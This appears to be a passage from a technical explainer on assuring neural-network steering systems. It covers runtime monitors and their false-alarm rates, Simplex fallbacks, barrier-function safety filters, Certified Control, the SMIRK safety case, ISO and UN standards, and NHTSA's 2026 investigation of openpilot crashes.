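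*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes a monitor that directly forecasts a measure of safety, such as how close the system will come to breaking a requirement. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks its predictions on new simulated drives and uses the results to improve.

### When most alarms are false

DAVE-2 processes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. If 0.1% of images from safe driving triggered false alarms, independently of one another, the driver would get 108 false alarms an hour.

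A monitor that classifies three-second windows instead of single images makes fewer decisions, 1,200 an hour. The table below applies SelfOracle's rates in sunshine to two cars travelling at 90 km/h. One fails every five minutes, about as often as DAVE-2 needed a takeover in 2016. The other fails every 500 km, or 5.6 hours, like PilotNet in 2020. The calculation assumes that the monitor can predict each failure in only one window, and that windows are independent.

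| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms per hour | 55 | 2.4 |
| Correct alarms, if the car fails every 5 minutes | 14% | 74% |
| Correct alarms, if the car fails every 5.6 hours | 0.25% | 4% |

The monitor is the same for both cars, but the better car has far fewer failures to detect. Even with the stricter threshold, the monitor would raise about 24 false alarms on that car for every correct one. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because glare that affects one window often affects the next. This clustering reduces the number of separate alarms, but bad weather increases it.

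RiskMonitor's results show a similar pattern. Xiong and colleagues set it to catch half of all collisions. In simulated scenarios where about half of the samples led to a collision, 95% of its alarms were correct. On recordings of ordinary driving, 47% to 63% were correct, depending on which of four planners was used.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the alarm triggers. A rate of 55 an hour can be acceptable if the monitor saves images for later retraining, but not if it makes the vehicle brake hard on a motorway.

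### Handing over to a simpler controller

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) describes the Simplex design, which runs two controllers side by side. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify, takes over at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the simpler controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The Boeing 777 similarly has a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

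The hand-written steering rule from the bicycle-model example could serve as the simpler controller. It keeps the car in its lane at 25 m/s on a straight road from any state where its barrier certificate, V = y² + 0.094θ², is below 0.81, so those states can form the recovery region.

A car 0.5 m off centre and pointing 1 degree outwards has V ≈ 0.34, so the network can keep driving. At 3 degrees, V is about 1.1 and the proof no longer covers a takeover, even though the car is still inside its lane. The switch therefore has to happen before V reaches 0.81, with a margin for delay and for how much V can rise in one control cycle.

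Engineers no longer have to trust the network, but they have to trust the simple controller, the switch, the vehicle model, and the measurements of lateral error and heading. In a camera-based car, those measurements may come from another neural network.

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to networks that plan a path. It uses the bicycle model to predict three seconds ahead. If enough recent predictions show a collision, a rule-based driver takes over and returns control only after consecutive safe predictions. In simulation, Argus prevented 64% of the safety violations of three driving systems. In one of the two benchmarks, however, the simulator gave Argus perfect information about the vehicle's surroundings.

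A command can be safe in itself and still make the route impossible to complete, for example by keeping the car in the wrong lane before an exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks for this before the car carries out a command. In its simulated tests, early detection helped only if the fallback could recover.

### Filtering each steering command

A safety filter leaves the network in control and changes its command only as much as necessary. One common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter accepts a command only if

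dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may fall, so it never drops below zero. If the network's command breaks the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

For the car at 25 m/s, the certificate above gives a suitable function, h = 0.81 − y² − 0.094θ². Let positive values of y, θ and δ mean left, with angles in degrees. The bicycle model gives dy/dt = 0.436θ and dθ/dt = 9.26δ, so the inequality becomes

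−0.87yθ − 1.74θδ ≥ −αh

If the car points to the left, θ is positive, and rearranging gives an upper limit on the steering command:

δ ≤ (αh − 0.87yθ) / (1.74θ)

With α = 1 per second and the car pointing 1 degree to the left, the limits are:

| Distance left of centre | Permitted steering |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | At most 0.36° left |
| 0.5 m | At most 0.02° left |
| 0.8 m | At least 0.36° right |

If the network commands 0.5 degrees to the left, the filter straightens the wheels almost completely at 0.5 m off centre and turns them to the right at 0.8 m. An acceptable command always exists because the hand-written rule keeps h from falling.

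The filter needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but it depends on the same measurements as the Simplex switch. If the lane detector wrongly reports that a centred car is 0.8 m too far left and pointing 1 degree left, the filter forces a right turn, away from the centre. The formula also assumes a straight road and no steering delay, so a real filter needs extra terms or safety margins.

### Making the controller supply evidence

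Jackson and colleagues consider perception a weaker link than control. They argue that a monitor with its own perception system can't simultaneously be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to catch real hazards and tolerant enough to avoid needless interventions. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so their alternative, Certified Control, requires the main controller to submit a certificate containing its proposed action and the sensor data that justify it. The sensor digitally signs the data so the controller can't alter them.

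For lane lines, the check works like this:

1. The controller submits the camera image, a curve for each lane line as seen from above, and the numbers needed to convert between the two views.
2. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on a US motorway.
3. It picks out edges and bright areas in the image, then searches for the shape of each line. The best match must be strong enough and lie where the controller placed the line.
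4. If either check fails, the monitor rejects the certificate. In one version, it then stops the car, and it also does so if no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds.

Jackson and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded openpilot drives, including one on a rainy night. It found several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. But the monitor also rejected lanes when queuing cars hid the lines or a line had faded. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt normal driving. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, long enough for DAVE-2's camera to take five more images.

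They also tested a one-tenth-scale car on a floor marked with coloured tape. Extra strips of tape misled its simple lane detector, and the monitor rejected the false lines every time. Another test imitated an incident in which a Tesla apparently mistook a reflection along a concrete barrier for a lane line. They put one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that the two looked like a lane in the camera image. They added lidar points to the certificate, and the monitor rejected the certificate because one line was not on the ground.

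With this design, engineers still have to trust the sensors, the monitor, the low-level controller, the steering and the brakes. In the raised-tape test, they also had to trust the main controller's estimate of where the ground was. The lane monitor has 325 lines of code, about a third as many as the model car's simple lane detector, but Jackson and colleagues have not proved it correct. The only monitor they have proved correct is a separate 32-line one that uses lidar to check for obstacles ahead.

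Certified Control does not suit every steering network. DAVE-2 does not output the lane lines that a certificate needs. Recent openpilot networks output lane lines but don't steer by them, so a valid certificate would not show that the car is following its lane.

### Steering limits and the driver

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the steering angle or motor torque, and on how fast either can change. Engineers can test it like any other conventional code, as comma.ai does. It doesn't use the camera, so it works however badly the network misreads the road. Engineers still have to trust the code, the speed and steering sensors, and the motor to follow the limited command.

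A limit on the wheel angle has to allow the sharpest bend on the route. At 25 m/s, a bend with a radius of 400 m needs a wheel angle of 0.39 degrees. On a straight road, the same angle takes the car out of its lane in 1.1 seconds. If the wheels can turn by no more than 0.4 degrees per second, the car takes 1.5 seconds to leave the lane. Such limits only delay the effect of a lasting error, which is why the dirty-road attacks on openpilot succeeded despite them.

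A torque limit can also let the driver overpower the motor, which makes the driver the final fallback. Sato and colleagues used 2.5 seconds as a typical reaction time, but the car in this example leaves its lane in 1.5 seconds. A warning three seconds ahead would leave the driver only half a second to steer back, and the ensembles in Grewal and colleagues' study missed 16% of failures that far in advance.

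The driver must also pay attention. Jackson and colleagues point out that people become less vigilant when they supervise automation, and frequent false alarms probably make this worse. *UniSTPA* (2025), a hazard analysis of end-to-end driving, lists several ways a takeover request can fail. The monitor may be slow to detect a sudden change in conditions, the message may arrive late, or the driver may miss it at high speed. It proposes a four-level response that starts with a takeover request and ends with switching the system off. That last step is safe only if the driver is already steering or the car has stopped.

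## Safety cases, standards and vehicle regulation

A safety case connects narrow claims, each supported by its own evidence, to the broad claim that the vehicle is safe. A developer may have tested a steering network, proved a bound on its controller and added a monitor without showing that the vehicle is safe, because each piece of evidence supports only a narrow claim. Writing out the safety case reveals which connections between the claims lack evidence.

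### A small safety case for lane keeping

A team can test the claim "the vehicle stays in its lane within its operational design domain" only after defining it with numbers. In this example, the domain is dry motorways in daylight at up to 90 km/h, with clearly marked lanes 3.6 m wide and no bend tighter than a 400 m radius. The 1.8 m wide car from the earlier examples stays in its lane as long as its lateral error is below 0.9 m. The results in this table are invented, but a team could obtain each of them with methods described earlier.

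| Subclaim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A lateral error below 0.9 m keeps the whole car in its lane | Widths of the car and the lane | A car at an angle takes up more width |
| The network stays within that limit in simulation | No failures on 1,000 roads drawn at random from the domain | The simulator may leave out something that matters |
| The real car does the same | No failures in 30 randomly chosen repeats on the real car | 30 drives are a small sample |
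| The tests would notice a faulty network | The tests kill 45 of 50 killable mutants | Planted faults may not resemble real ones |
| The system notices when it leaves the domain | The monitor flags 18 of 20 staged exits, such as sudden rain | It missed two, and the driver may react too late to the others |
| Customers' cars run the tested software | Version records | Every retrained network needs new tests |

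A simple correction to the geometry accounts for the car's heading. If a 4.5 m car is angled 2 degrees from the lane's direction, its front corner sticks out about 8 cm further, so the limit should be about 0.82 m.

The evidence that the simulation results hold on the road is much weaker. At 95% confidence, the 1,000 simulated drives are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and the 30 repeats are consistent with up to about 10% of the simulator's passes being wrong. The real car could therefore leave its lane on about one road in ten. Another 10,000 simulated drives would barely change that figure, but 300 faultless drives in the real car would lower it to about 1.3%.

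The mutation score supports only the subclaim about the tests. If the roads are a random sample and the team judges each drive correctly, the 0.3% limit holds regardless of the mutation score. The score is more useful for tests picked by hand or found by search, because those tests don't give a failure rate. It can also show that the rule for judging a drive is too lenient.

The five surviving mutants may be more useful to the team than the score, because the team can add a test for each one or explain why none is needed. A mutant that steers badly only on bends tighter than 400 m, for instance, is harmless within this domain. Researchers have not yet compared mutants of steering networks with real faults, so even a perfect score would only weakly support the subclaim.

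### AMLAS and the SMIRK case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, published with the software and data behind it. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. It is designed only for rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK doesn't steer, but its safety case shows what the evidence for a learned component looks like.

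The researchers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. It has six stages, which together produce 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence:

1. **Set the scope.** SMIRK must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
2. **Write requirements for the learned component.** The researchers turned the rule into numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
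3. **Justify the data.** They simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and used different human figures for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Train the network** and test it internally.
5. **Verify it.** Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network tested it on unseen images.
6. **Test the whole system** and record its known errors.

SMIRK's learned component has two parts. A detector looks for pedestrians, and an autoencoder like SelfOracle's rejects objects that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. These are the verification results for the main requirements:

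| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the component meets every requirement, but they checked the last one against a limit of 3%. Under that requirement, 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, so the limit should have been 1%. By that limit, neither version meets all four requirements. The detector alone raises too many false alarms. Adding the autoencoder fixes that but rejects too many real pedestrians. Within 50 m, it increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. SMIRK also never rechecks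 an object it has rejected, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for a real person.

In the whole-system tests, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian immediately in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away. The car was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have slowed it to about 3 m/s, so the fault probably lies between the radar and the brakes. The test still counted as a pass because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake. The results support the claim that the network recognises pedestrians but do not show that the car avoids them.

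The evidence on false alarms is also narrow. Borg and colleagues point out that a simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, and they used only five simple shapes, such as cones and spheres. Real roads can also contain animals, signs and rubbish.

A team could use AMLAS for a steering network, but stage 2 would be harder than for pedestrian detection because several steering angles may be acceptable for the same image. Most of the useful requirements would therefore concern how the car drives, and the team would check them in stage 6. A mutation score would fit in stage 5 as evidence that the verification images can expose a faulty network, although SMIRK's test strategy doesn't include one.

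### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Developers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to control (1 to 3). In effect, the sum determines how rigorous the development must be, from level A for a total of 7 to level D for 10. Sudden unwanted steering on a motorway could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If a torque limit lets almost any driver overpower the motor, the control rating falls to 1 and the hazard drops to level B.

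A steering network can cause a crash without malfunctioning in this sense. If low sun hides a lane line and the network follows a crack in the road instead, every component has worked as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and then estimate how likely the remaining unknown conditions are. The standard includes foreseeable misuse and would cover a misleading road repair, but it excludes deliberate attacks such as the patches that Sato and colleagues designed to fool openpilot.

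ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the learned component, evidence that the data suit those requirements, an assurance argument, and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO may later turn into a full standard.

UL 4600 lists the topics that the safety case for a self-driving vehicle must address. It also requires an independent assessment and calls for developers to keep measuring whether the case's assumptions hold on the road. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance. The standard is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a lane-keeping assistant falls outside its scope.

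None of the four requires a mutation score or a formal proof for a neural network. ISO 26262 comes closest, because it recommends formal verification for ordinary software units at its two highest levels and mentions code mutations as one way to inject faults. But it uses fault injection to check how the software handles a fault, not how thorough the tests are. Developers can still offer mutation scores or proofs as evidence if they explain which claim each supports.

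### UN rules

UN vehicle regulations apply in countries that have adopted them, including the EU member states, the UK and Japan, but not the United States. A manufacturer must get a type of vehicle approved before selling it. Three regulations matter most for steering:

| Regulation | What it covers | Tests of behaviour | Audit of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R79 | Steering equipment, including lane keeping with the driver's hands on the wheel | Track tests | Limited to the safety design of the electronics |
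| R171 | Assistance systems that control steering and speed while the driver supervises | Track and public-road tests | Yes, with reporting after sale |
| R157 | Automated lane keeping, where the driver may stop watching the road until the system asks for a takeover | Track and public-road tests | Yes, including how the company manages safety |

In R79's lane-keeping test, the car drives through a marked bend with nobody holding the wheel, at 80% to 90% of the maximum sideways acceleration that the manufacturer has declared. It passes if it doesn't cross a lane marking or move sideways too abruptly. The highest value that a manufacturer can declare for a passenger car is 3 m/s². At 25 m/s, a car with that declared value would be tested on bends with a radius of about 230 to 260 m, tighter than any in the worked safety case. But a few clean passes on a well-marked track don't show how the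 car handles glare or worn lines, and they don't give a useful failure rate.

R157 took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in 2023. Assessors examine the manufacturer's safety analysis as well as the car, and under R157 they should know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. This audit matters because track tests can cover only a small part of the situations the car will meet.

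The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted rules for automated driving in general, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. It has two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

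### The US position

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). No federal standard contains a lane-keeping test that a steering network must pass. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can examine a certification afterwards, investigate suspected defects and order recalls.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, when the cars were already carrying passengers. The audit will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some federal safety standards don't apply to the vehicle (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

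Most of NHTSA's work on driving software starts from how vehicles behave on the road. Since 2021, a standing order has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driver-assistance or automated systems (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). Sixteen crash reports led NHTSA to open an investigation in May 2026 into how competently the self-driving company Avride's system changes lanes and responds to other vehicles.

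Manufacturers also need evidence that a software fix works. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. It reported that every affected car had received the update by 17 November, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

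Congress could change this system. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes bills that would adjust the federal standards for automated vehicles or change the exemption rules, and lists new instructions to NHTSA among Congress's options.

### How many miles would be enough?

A regulator that relies on road experience needs a great deal of it. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving m miles without one is then

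P(no fatal crash) = e^(−λm).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a developer must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

m = ln(20) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rate used here, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is the US road death rate for 2013. The RAND Corporation popularized this calculation in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

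A large fleet can cover such distances quickly. If 30,000 cars each drove 10,000 miles a year with the system engaged, they would reach 275 million miles in 11 months. But the crash record would reflect both the system and its drivers, who may have prevented many crashes. Retraining the network also changes the system, so the count has to start again unless the developer can show that the old miles still apply.

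Lane departures are more frequent than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. To show that a car leaves its lane less than once in 10,000 miles, a developer needs about 30,000 miles without a departure. Those miles would support the claim in the worked safety case but would not establish a death rate.

### The openpilot investigation

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, of comma.ai's driver-assistance devices and the openpilot software that runs on them. The evaluation covers about 30,000 devices. NHTSA lists five crashes in which cars with these devices hit slow or stopped vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured a total of 11.

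NHTSA has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged during "multiple crashes", according to Lambert's report on the agency's opening document. The agency has not determined the cause, but its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". A preliminary evaluation can end without action or lead to a deeper analysis and a recall.

It is unclear what was controlling each car. 汽车商业评论 (2026), a Chinese motor-industry magazine, notes in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* that a device can be switched on without openpilot driving. On some models, openpilot only steers, while the car's original cruise control handles speed and braking. The failure to stop could then have come from the cruise control, which comma.ai didn't make.

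NHTSA believes that some of the cars may have used modified versions of openpilot, which anyone can make because the code is open. The tests that comma.ai runs on its own safety code would not apply to any part that another developer had changed. One of the fatal crashes seems to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* that a Toyota RAV4 running a modified version called FrogPilot hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.

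The number of deaths doesn't give a death rate either, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove with the system engaged. The problem affects factory-fitted systems as well as devices that owners fit themselves. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles on motorways.

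Lane-keeping evidence could not have ruled out crashes of this kind. A car can stay centred in its lane until it hits the vehicle in front, and it would still pass a test that measures only lateral error. The 1,000 simulated drives in the worked safety case could all take place on empty roads. A perfect mutation score would not rule out these crashes either if every mutant had a steering fault and no test included a stopped car.

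The developer would need a separate claim, such as "the vehicle stops before it hits anything in its lane". R157 similarly requires an automated system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle as well as keep in its lane. The evidence would have to cover both detection and braking. comma.ai acknowledges on its website that stationary vehicles can impair openpilot's cruise control. It also says that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it brakes, which IT之家 reports too. With a limit of 3.5 m/s², a typical value for adaptive cruise control, a car at 25 m/s needs 89 m to stop, compared with 39 m at 8 m/s². The system would therefore have to recognise a stopped car while it is still at least 3.6 seconds away at that speed. On car models where the original cruise control does the braking, comma.ai would need that evidence from the manufacturer.
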